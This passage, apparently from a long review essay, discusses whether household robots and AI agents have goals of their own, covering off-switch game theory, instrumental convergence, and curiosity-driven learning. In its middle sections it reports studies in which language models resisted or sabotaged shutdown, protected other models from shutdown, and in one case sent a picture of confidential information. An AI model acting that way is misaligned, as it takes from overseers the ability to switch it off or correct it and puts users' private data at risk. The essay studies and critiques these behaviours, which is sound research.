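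Only the bias toward later choices resembles the counting argument, and Gallow denies that it is a bias toward survival, although the two may favour the same option in a particular decision. The bias against leaving things to chance could even favour shutdown, since a switched-off robot is easier to predict than one roaming the house. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a robot with good instrumental reasons to resist the off switch might have none to resist retraining.

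Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes too much and usually fails. Resisting shutdown has drawbacks for a robot too. If its only goal is to bring the milk quickly, resisting delays the milk, and the family may return the robot to the shop. These drawbacks depend on the family being able to overcome its resistance, so they protect a household less from a very capable robot than from a clumsy one.

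Christian Tarsney (2025) defends more of Bostrom's thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defining power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. A destroyed agent can bring about only one distribution, the one that would follow without it. If a surviving agent could bring about the same distribution by doing nothing, survival gives it every option that destruction would, and usually more. An agent with a randomly drawn goal is then more likely to choose survival than destruction, and in typical cases is practically certain to.

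Much of the difference between Tarsney and Gallow comes from the assumption about doing nothing, which Tarsney calls an idealisation. In Gallow's main results, a world where the robot stands idle in the hall differs from one where it is off, and a random desire could favour either. This is especially important for alignment, because designers would like a robot to have the goal of shutting down when asked, and standing idle doesn't achieve that goal. An analysis that treats the two outcomes as the same can't represent the goal that would solve the problem. Tarsney does discuss agents with preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power, and accepts that no instrumental goal would be certain for all of them.

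He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Take ten outcomes and two positions. A *veto* lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A *boost* raises the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4 and leaves the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that would be happy with anything except a single disaster prefers the veto, which rules the disaster out. An agent that wants one particular outcome and is indifferent to the rest prefers the boost, which gives it a chance of 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict little about agents in a complicated world where none can get close to absolute power, and a household robot is normally in that position.

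In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the thesis has a gap at an earlier point, because it needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on fit. If staying on promotes the delivery by making it more likely, the account must specify what the delivery robot's staying on is compared with. If a second household robot would take over the parcel, shutting down the first makes no difference to whether the parcel arrives. A robot whose goal is that *the parcel arrives* then has no reason to resist, but a robot whose goal is that *it delivers the parcel* still does. Designers can choose between those goals, and the choice could matter more than how intelligent the robot is.

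### Why trained goals are not random draws

Nobody chooses a robot's goals at random. A random choice is as likely to produce a robot that values waiting in the pantry forever as one that values waiting by the front door. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

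Suppose that 95 percent of the time, training gives the robot an overriding goal of accepting shutdown, and otherwise gives it one of the random goals above. The chance that its goal favours staying on is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent. This result depends much more on the 95 percent than on the 90 percent, and counting goals doesn't show how reliable training is.

A robot whose goal isn't random needn't be safer, though. Most goals worth giving a robot require it to be running. A reward for every parcel delivered favours staying on more reliably than a random goal does, because there is always another parcel to deliver. The random draw also assigns the nine rooms independent values, but a robot that cares only about parcels might value all nine equally if it could deliver parcels from each.

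Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the argument to learned goals in 2023. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises their result, an agent that has learned one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The same problem underlies goal misgeneralisation. If nobody used the off switch during training, an agent would have earned the same reward whether its goal favoured accepting shutdown or resisting it. *The Veto Variable* accepts the theorems within their assumptions but notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. It
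 treats it as an open empirical question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### A robot that isn't sure what people want

Designers can also try to give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Nate Soares and colleagues earlier proposed adjusting the robot's goal so that it would let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. They propose instead making the robot aim at whatever is valuable to a person while remaining unsure what that is.

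They analyse this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that has value U for the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once and bypass the human, which yields U
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, yielding U, or switches the robot off, yielding 0
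- switch itself off, which yields 0

The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never below zero, and that it is above zero whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot loses nothing by letting the human decide.

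Suppose the delivery robot is about to clear the dining table. With probability 0.7, the family has finished with everything on it, and clearing it is worth +10. With probability 0.3, there is a half-finished jigsaw on the table, and clearing it is worth −5. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5. If it waits, the human will stop it only if there is a jigsaw, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10, or 7. The robot should wait, and its incentive to do so is the difference, 1.5.

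All of this depends on the human's decision being related to what is good for the human. If the switch went off at random, as it might in a lightning storm, waiting would only reduce the chance of clearing the table. Waiting also doesn't help if the robot is already certain what the action is worth, because it learns nothing by asking and has a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think deferring is always desirable. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

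To model ordinary human error, they use

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. At β = 5, the human would wrongly stop the robot from clearing a finished table 12 percent of the time and wrongly let it clear away the jigsaw 27 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.8, still more than the 5.5 for acting. At β = 10, the error rates rise to 27 and 38 percent, waiting is worth about 4.6, and the robot should go ahead without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this error model unrealistic in most cases and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice turns out to depend on just five statistics.

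### Adding a reason to stay on

The robot in the published game cares only about what is valuable to the human. This extension adds a bonus *b* that the robot gets whenever it stays on, and that the human ignores when deciding whether to stop it. The human never makes mistakes and stops only harmful acts. Acting at once is now worth 5.5 + *b*. Waiting is worth 0.7 × (10 + *b*), or 7 + 0.7*b*, because the robot loses the bonus whenever the human switches it off.

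| Bonus *b* | Act at once | Wait for the human | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | Wait |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.4 | Wait |
| 5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | Equal |
| 6 | 11.5 | 11.2 | Act |

The robot defers as long as *b* is below 5, the size of the harm. The two choices differ only when there is a jigsaw on the table, and in that case acting causes a harm of 5 and gains the bonus *b*. The probability of a jigsaw doesn't affect the threshold, so making the robot less certain won't restore deference once the bonus is larger than the harm. With several possible harms, the threshold is the average harm in the cases where the human would intervene. A robot with a bonus of 2 would therefore wait before doing something seriously harmful but bypass people when the harm is minor.

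Even if a robot has no stake in its own survival, the bonus could come from a homeostatic drive, a carelessly added reward for hours in service, or a preference that arose in training. Such a stake would be another source of *b*, perhaps a large one that designers couldn't adjust. An intrinsic goal could therefore make the control problem harder, but the problem can arise without one. The game also assumes that the robot compares expected values. A language-model planner may not do this, so one has to test such planners to find out how they behave.

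### The robot dog and the red button

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has run such a test on a physical robot. The group's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog controlled by a language model, which received images from the dog's camera, issued movement commands and had to patrol a room. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" that, if pressed, would shut the robot down on its next action.

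When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot dog and in 52 of 100 trials in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

Resistance in three out of ten trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the lower figure for the physical dog is no evidence that a real body makes resistance rarer. The test does show that a planner can interfere with a real robot's shutdown in the kind of design where people assign all the main goals. It doesn't show why, because the dog hadn't finished its patrol when the person pressed the button, and a drive to survive would look the same as an attempt to complete the task.

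The larger experiments use language models without bodies. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The models differed greatly, and some interfered in up to 97 percent of trials despite explicit instructions not to.

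The wording and position of that instruction had a large effect on whether models obeyed it. To the researchers' surprise, models were consistently less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This could matter for household robots, because a manufacturer would probably put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt. More capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so the differences between conditions are more useful than the exact rates, which may be a poor guide to current robots.

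### Survival or an unfinished task?

Researchers at Google DeepMind examined those contrasts in an environment closely modelled on Palisade's. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request a series of maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. When it requested the third problem, it received a warning that its next request would shut the machine down. Complying meant making the request anyway and losing the chance to submit. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in each condition:

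| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 percent figure overstates the resistance because the researchers counted anything except an immediate request as non-compliance, including attempts to save results or submit them early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their trials, 500 for each condition, once the instructions gave shutdown priority.

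The model did not resist most when it was told that it would be wiped, and it did not resist after the maths was done. A strong drive to survive should have produced both patterns, so it explains these results badly. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions were a better explanation, although they didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. Gemini's written reasoning gives this conclusion some support. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 percent of the non-compliant trials without advance warning, and in 89 percent of the smaller number with a warning. The researchers compared Gemini's situation to an escape room, where a player might take a threat to end the game as another puzzle.

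In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found that it worked less well than the wording its researchers had written. An independent replication, done in a week for a project programme run by the training organisation BlueDot, used Palisade's code with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's original instructions and in none of 100 runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

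A thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a million households that each switched off a robot once a day would see 3,000 failures daily. The researchers also warned that resistance might reappear in a modified version of the environment.

Ambiguity may not fully account for the resistance. In the discussion that followed the post, one critic argued that the results were what instrumental convergence predicts. On this account, the model resists because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but a clear order to accept shutdown carries more weight. The critic seems right about Omohundro's argument. A robot that has delivered the coffee no longer needs to stay on, so full compliance after the task is finished fits that argument well. The results count against survival as a powerful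 final goal, but they support the idea that an assigned task can produce resistance.

One of the researchers replied that this was only "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model resists because of a task it has just received. The researcher considered a model with a general tendency to preserve itself across conversations much more worrying, and argued that if people can give a model its goals in plain language, they can also tell it that accepting shutdown comes first. The critic doubted that people could anticipate and forbid every harmful but useful subgoal, and thought the same subgoals would arise again whenever a model received a new task.

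They agree about most of the evidence but disagree about how reliably instructions will control more capable systems. Even the narrow kind of resistance is bad enough in a household robot, because it would appear when the robot was in the middle of something, which is when a person is most likely to need the switch. Another participant suggested testing a conflict between shutdown and a goal the model had acquired in training. That would come closer to testing goals that a household can't remove by rewording a request.

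### Playing the part of a robot

A model might also resist shutdown because it is imitating characters who don't want to die. Claude Sonnet 3.5 may have imitated robots in distress in this way when it wrote about "docking anxiety" in *Butter-Bench*. The longer excerpt that Sharrock and colleagues print includes a line spoken by HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew. In another trial, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pass the butter, and it instead quoted a cartoon robot that is horrified to learn that passing butter is its purpose. The robot's battery wasn't low and its dock wasn't broken in that trial, but the request matched the cartoon's script.

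Repeated failure might have been enough to prompt the text about docking, even without the low battery. The model kept receiving the same order to dock and kept failing, with the battery at 19 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

The episode led Sharrock and colleagues to test whether a low battery could put a robot's planner under pressure. They let the battery run down, made the charger appear broken, and offered to fix it if the model shared confidential information from an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen. GPT-5 refused to share a picture but revealed where the laptop was.

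This test reveals a security problem whatever the explanation, but it provides little evidence that the robot gave up a secret to save itself. Sharrock and colleagues caution that Claude may not have understood that the information was confidential, and they note on their project page that the picture was very blurry. It is also unclear whether the battery mattered. In the exchanges they print, a colleague only asks the robot to go to a desk and report what it sees, and a helpful robot with a full battery might have done the same. Finding out would require repeating the request with a working charger.

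Imitation could also explain how chatbots behaved in some of the more dramatic tests. Quanta Magazine describes one in which a chatbot was told to promote renewable energy at all costs. It then read a company email saying that the company had abandoned that aim and would shut it down. The email also pointed to a way to avoid the shutdown. Hinton's public summary was "They want to survive like we do." But the chatbot had been assigned a goal that allowed no exceptions, and the scenario followed a familiar science fiction plot. We can't tell from such a test whether a chatbot that resists shutdown wants to survive, is pursuing its assigned goal, or is imitating how such stories usually continue.

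In newer experiments, the model's own survival is not at stake. Fortune (2026) reports on research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve *other* models, more often when they had information that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns from human data, since people protect relatives and even strangers. They also mentioned a general aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity" as possible explanations. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, describes this as a third stage of preservation-oriented behaviour, after models that protect their own preferences and models that respond to threats of replacement. Yang adds that it often appears without any explicit incentive.

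Finishing an assigned task explains peer preservation less well than it explains the maths experiments, because another model's shutdown needn't interfere with the task. Imitation of how loyal friends behave explains it better. But in a household with two robots, one that blocks the other's off switch out of imitation is as hard to control as one that wants its companion to survive. The explanation does affect the remedy. Clearer priorities should help if the robot is finishing a task, and different training data might help if it is imitating. If it had a final goal of surviving, neither would be enough unless it also removed or outweighed that goal.

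The most informative experiment for robots would be easy to run. Palisade could let the dog finish its patrol, give it nothing further to do, and then press the button. A planner whose only goal was to complete the patrol should let the dog shut down, as Gemini let its machine shut down after the maths. If the planner still resisted, an unfinished patrol could not be the reason.

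## Robots that choose what to learn

In *open-ended learning*, a robot starts without an assigned task, unlike the machines in the shutdown experiments. It sets its own practice goals, works on one for a while, and then moves on to another. If any current robots have goals of their own, these seem like good candidates.

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, describe one way to judge such a robot. It first explores freely, and then people assign it goals that it did not know about while exploring. Its performance across all those goals measures how well it explored. For example, a delivery robot might spend its first week in a new home pushing chairs around without being asked, which would help the first time someone wanted a parcel from behind a chair.

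### Learning progress

A robot without a task still needs something to make it prefer one activity to another, so researchers give it an internal reward. *Novelty* rewards it for meeting something it hasn't met before, such as a new umbrella stand. *Surprise* rewards it when a prediction turns out wrong, for instance when a door that has always been open is shut. *Growing competence* rewards it for getting better at something, such as closing a drawer eight times in ten when it used to manage three. (Some researchers use empowerment in the same role.)

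Surprise has a well-known defect, which is that anything random goes on being surprising forever. One remedy is to reward the fall in the robot's errors instead of the errors themselves. Let ē(t) be the average prediction error over the latest batch of tries with a toy, and ē(t − τ) the average over the batch before. The learning progress is

LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

Suppose the robot has two toys. A rubber duck squeaks only when the robot presses its left side, and a box lights up red or blue at random. Before each press, the robot predicts what will happen. Its error is the share of wrong predictions in a batch of 100 presses.

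| Batch | Duck: error | Duck: progress | Box: error | Box: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for surprise would soon abandon the duck and press the box indefinitely, while one rewarded for progress would play with the duck until it had mastered it and then look for something else. By the fifth batch, neither toy offers the second robot any more progress, because it has already mastered the duck and there was never anything to learn from the box.

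The figures for the box are long-run averages. In batches of 100, chance alone would typically move the box's progress up or down by about 0.07. In batches of 10, the shift would be about 0.22, which is more than the duck's progress ever reaches, so a robot using batches that small could easily mistake luck for learning. The same formula measures growing competence if ē is the share of failed attempts at a skill.

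### A robot dog on a play mat

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner built robots around this idea and described them in "Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development" (2007). In their Playground Experiment, they put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat among toys. The dog could turn its head, swing a paw to bash a toy, or crouch to bite one. Its sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had set something swinging. As the dog gained experience, its software sorted situations into regions, kept a separate predictor for each, and usually chose the action with the highest expected learning progress.

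The dog went through stages that nobody had scheduled. At first it moved more or less at random. Then it spent periods mostly looking, mostly biting or mostly bashing, often at empty space. Only later did it bite the toy it could bite and bash the one it could bash. The same paper describes a simulated robot whose sounds affected a toy. Sounds in one pitch range brought the toy to the robot, sounds in another made it stop, and sounds in a third made it move at random. The robot concentrated on the two predictable effects in turn and spent little time on the random one.

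The dog's goal of biting a certain toy was self-generated, since no one specified it. But Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner wrote the rule that made biting worth practising. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) says that when there is no external reward or specified goal, researchers often choose an agent's objective function from a range of intrinsic motivations. The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, where it means doing something for its inherent satisfactions, but the formulas don't require any satisfaction.

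### Choosing the tissue box

Recent curious robots can do far more than earlier ones. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes ten robots, each with a different random seed, that learned to act on short commands. With every form of curiosity switched on, the robots trained on a third of the possible commands and eventually carried out 85.1 percent of those they had never practised. Midway through training, they often behaved as if they were playing instead of doing what the command specified.

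The robots in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) state their practice goals in English. A team of language-model agents looks at a simulated scene, proposes things to try ("I wonder what happens if I lift the lever..."), writes programs to control the robot, and saves whatever works in a library of skills. A fixed formula chooses among the proposals:

score = N × F, where F = 4r(1 − r)

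N is the proposal's novelty, calculated as the average of 1/√(n + 1) over its pairings of an object with a skill, where n is the number of earlier attempts at each pairing. r is a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. F is highest when r is one half, so tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless score higher.

In one round, the robot faced a cabinet with an open drawer, a cloth and a box of tissues. All the proposals in the ranking were completely new, so N was 1 and only F mattered:

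| Proposal | Estimated success r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |

The system ruled out a fifth proposal, picking up the cloth, because the simulator didn't support it. The robot's lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 uses, which gave a cautious estimate of 0.19 for its success rate. The robot tried the tissue box and failed four times because it did not grip the box near its centre, so the system drafted a new helper program to centre the grasp.

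This formula rewards intermediate difficulty rather than progress. If a skill worked half the time by luck, F would stay close to 1 however long the robot practised. The robot would switch to another skill only once N had fallen far enough, and N takes 99 attempts to fall to 0.1.

The practice helped. On a set of new simulated tasks, a standard robot agent succeeded 23.2 percent of the time without skills from earlier practice, 24.7 percent with skills from randomly chosen practice, and 32.3 percent with skills from practice guided by curiosity. On a physical robot, successes at simple cube tasks rose from 24 to 31 out of 80 attempts with the skills, a difference that could be chance. The results for swapping cubes and closing a drawer are more convincing, with successes rising from 2 to 15 out of 60 attempts.

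### Thirty hours with nothing to do

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave each coding assistant a simulated body on an island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left it there for thirty hours. They used no curiosity formula. In the main experiment, thirteen agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Their instructions set no task, but a file described the agent as curious, easily bored, and interested in exploring and learning. Whenever an agent stopped, the software prompted it to continue.

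The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled the rock at cubes, and experimented with how throwing worked. One spelled its name in cubes. It also threw the ring into the sea, then built a heart as a memorial to the ring. Another set itself the challenge of hopping round a circle of eight cubes without touching the ground. A third never climbed onto a raised platform and spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground.

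Agents with thirty hours of experience also generally did better than new agents on four tests, such as building a tall tower quickly. Their skill depended on their written notes. When Cloos and colleagues deleted the notes on a technique, performance dropped on the test that needed it, and when they deleted a false belief from the notes, it improved.

This case is the hardest to dismiss by pointing to a built-in rule. The file includes an instruction to be curious, but it doesn't mention bowling or memorials. Those presumably come from the human writing the model was trained on, so the agents' goals come from both a page of instructions and a vast body of text. Nobody specified the goals or could have derived them from a formula like N × F, so they are self-generated in a fuller sense than the robot dog's biting. It is less clear that the agents had anything at stake, because the island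 reset every hour, and an agent that called losing the ring a tragedy could have picked it up again after the next reset.

### The autonomy-alignment problem

A household might soon tire of a curious robot. If the delivery robot were rewarded for novelty, it could search a visitor's bag because it has never seen what's inside, drop glasses to find out how they break, or enter the one room the family told it to stay out of, since that room would be the most novel in the house. Even if it did no harm, it could spend weeks learning about the curtains instead of anything the household needs.

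Baldassarre and colleagues call this the *autonomy-alignment problem*. People want the robot to do certain things, avoid others, and discover useful things that nobody thought to request. More freedom helps the robot make these discoveries but puts the other two aims at risk. The researchers compare the problem to any learning system's choice between using what already works and trying something new, except that here the choice is about which objectives to pursue.

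The framework has three levels. People hold *purposes*, such as "sort fruits into different containers", which don't depend on a particular setting. The robot holds *desires*, its equally general internal versions of these purposes. A desire here is a stored objective with a value attached, and the term doesn't imply feeling. In a particular setting, both purposes and desires become *goals*. For example, sorting fruit could mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

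A robot's desires come in two forms. A *need* is a desire that the designer hardwires before the robot leaves the factory, such as keeping the battery charged or collecting pictures of fruit to learn from. A *mission*, such as sorting the fruit, is a desire that the robot acquires while running, usually from what people say or show it.

The robot also has to weigh its desires against each other. Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a robot with a mission to visit a person during the day and a need to recharge. The robot multiplies the value of each desire by its priority and adds up the results. At first, visiting has priority 10 and recharging has priority 2, so recharging wins only when its value is more than five times that of a visit, and the robot risks running out of power. It also disturbs the person's sleep by wandering past at night. The user then lowers the visit's priority to 5 and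 gives night visits a negative value, and the robot behaves sensibly.

A desire is aligned with a purpose if both pick out the same states of the world in every setting. In simplified notation,

{s in S_d : h(s) is in P} = {s in S_d : r(s) is in D}, for every setting d

S_d is the set of possible states of setting d, P is the person's purpose, and D is the robot's desire. The function h describes how the person perceives and represents a state, and r describes how the robot does.

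Suppose the robot learns its mission by watching someone sort bananas and pineapples. It may acquire the desire "put fruit of the same kind together" or the desire "put fruit of the same colour together". In the first kitchen, both desires are satisfied by exactly the states the person wants. In the second kitchen, the apples and pears are all green, and a robot that sorts by colour puts everything in the pot. The CoinRun agent went wrong in the same way. Because the condition covers every setting, including ones nobody has seen, sorting fruit correctly in any number of kitchens can't prove that a robot meets it.

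A robot can fail even if it has the right desire, because success also depends on perception. For example, a robot told to throw out rotten fruit may keep a pear because it doesn't see the bruise on the underside.

### From a sentence to a drive

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, put the framework to work. One language model discusses a request with the user until the user agrees that it has understood. Another turns the agreed description into missions, and a third writes a *drive* for each mission, a formula that should reach zero only when the robot has accomplished it. For a red apple that belongs on the right side of the table, the drive was

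max(0, 0.5 − x)

where x is the apple's position from left to right. At x = 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and anywhere beyond 0.5 it is zero. Taken literally, the formula would also be satisfied if the apple rolled off the right-hand edge onto the floor. The user would be unlikely to catch this, because the user approves the description in words and not the formula.

When the request was to stack cylinders by size, the drives were invalid in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity left in the agreed description. Ambiguous descriptions often produced different drives between runs, and they suggest asking the user again when this happens. The method can work well once the purpose is clear. A robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a button if the cylinder was out of reach, consistently succeeded in three or four steps.

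Purposes can also guide curiosity without replacing it. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) gave a simulated robot arm the purpose of learning to manipulate either blue or green objects. They kept its reward for novelty and added equal rewards for getting close to the relevant cube and for lifting it. The arm learned to put that cube in a box, which two ordinary curiosity-driven systems never began to learn, but it did somewhat worse with the other cube. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three training runs per purpose. The trade-off is to be expected, since practising with one cube leaves less time for the other.

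### Who chose the rule

Curious robots choose particular goals, often ones nobody could have named in advance, but they choose by a rule that somebody else wrote. The agents on the island are a partial exception. Baldassarre and colleagues likewise describe needs as "designer-encoded purposes". They also allow a robot to create missions that nobody gave it, but these support needs or missions it already has.

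As with thirst, an outside origin doesn't settle whether a robot's curiosity is an intrinsic goal. The larger problem is that the robot has nothing at stake. A child with nothing to do is miserable, which is bad for the child, but when a robot's learning progress falls to zero, a number changes and the robot does something else. The four failures with the tissue box were useful to the robot's developers and, as far as anyone can tell, neither good nor bad for the robot. Those who require a system to produce its own norms would also object that the robot didn't produce the rule it follows, but its curiosity falls short of an intrinsic goal even without that requirement.

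In "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), Yann LeCun proposes an agent with an *intrinsic cost* module that measures its "discomfort". The agent plans its actions to keep this low. The module might favour a full battery, contact with people, and new situations, the last of which would make the agent curious. LeCun wants the module hardwired so that learning can't change the agent's basic drives. Another module can adjust how much each drive counts to suit the task, and a *critic* learns to predict future discomfort.

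Baldassarre and colleagues let a robot acquire new desires from its users, whereas LeCun's agent keeps the same basic drives for life and learns only how to satisfy them. Fixed drives give designers more control over the agent's final goals, but not over everything it will pursue. Its critic learns from experience and can learn the wrong thing. Even with the agent's intrinsic cost module unchanged, it could then mistake a router for its charger, like the robot that learned to follow green lamps.

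## Whether robots should be given needs

LeCun proposes building drives into a machine so that it has something to plan for. Antonio Damasio, Kingson Man and several colleagues want robots to have needs because they think a robot that can be harmed will treat people better. But a need of its own would also give a robot a further motive to avoid being switched off, so the proposal would need substantial benefits to justify that risk.

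Most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings and respond suitably. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), writing in *Science Robotics*, think this promotes sociopathic behaviour because it leaves out feeling, and they call for AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. If the delivery robot were trained only to perform sympathy, it might say something kind to someone lying in the hall and then steer round them with the parcel. Damasio told Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, that he wants a machine that will "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

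The comparison with sociopaths also suggests that vulnerability is not enough to make a robot kind. Human sociopaths have bodies that can starve and break, and as Crable notes, they do at least fear consequences for themselves, yet they feel little concern for other people. A robot would also need something that connects its own troubles with other people's.

### From a mortal body to care for others

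Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive that connection from embodiment. They start from two conditions, whose names they take from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first, "being-in-the-world", means that the agent is part of its environment, so events can change its sensors, its motors and even the policy that chooses its actions. Dust on the delivery robot's camera affects how it sees, and an overheated processor may affect how it decides. The second, "being-towards-death", means that the agent drifts toward terminal states unless it acts to counter the drift. In a terminal state, the agent's actions make no difference, and nothing outside it will reset it.

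An agent in this position needs a drive to maintain itself. It can't foresee every danger over a long period, so Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that it should maximise its long-run empowerment, or control over possible futures. Terminal states have zero empowerment, so the agent avoids them, as well as situations that would slowly reduce its options. To do this well, it needs a good causal model of the world, including other agents.

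Up to this point the agent looks after only itself. The argument depends mostly on the step from there to looking after others, which Christov-Moore and colleagues support in two ways. First, other agents can make futures possible that the robot couldn't reach alone. The household can replace its battery and unlock the garden gate, so the robot has a reason to keep the household able to do these things. Second, if an agent is part of the world and controls even its own body imperfectly, no sharp line separates self from surroundings. The agent may then come to treat whatever coordinates reliably with it, including a person, as part of itself.

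The first argument gives the robot a reason to help people who are useful to it. Christov-Moore and colleagues have eldercare in mind as one use, but a bedridden man of ninety needs a great deal of care and can do very little for a robot's options. They say that cooperation is advantageous in "sufficiently interdependent" settings and that restricting others is "frequently" a bad strategy. That is probably right, but a household would also want to know how the robot would act when cooperating doesn't benefit it or restricting someone does.

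The second argument has a different weakness. Reliable coordination can make someone seem like part of oneself, but a robot could make a person more predictable by confining them to a bedroom. Christov-Moore and colleagues would answer that confining people reduces what the robot and the person can achieve together. That answer depends on how much the robot gains from the person being free, so the argument again rests on the person's usefulness to the robot.

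They also expect mortal agents to be cautious about anything irreversible. A robot that has learned how much harder it is to mend a glass jar than to take off its lid should avoid drastic gambles. This caution would be useful, but it also applies to the off switch, because being off fits their definition of a terminal state unless the robot's model of the world includes someone switching it on again.

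Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. But an agent with a stake in the world may still fail to look after it, just as people have depleted many of the fisheries they depend on.

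### Feeding the partner

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man (2024) tested whether simulated agents with needs would help each other. They began with a game based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy falls to low with probability 0.1 per step and stays low until the agent is fed. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

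The Possessor learns from a homeostatic reward, which pays it for reducing a drive. In two of the four conditions, part of the Partner's drive counts toward its own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

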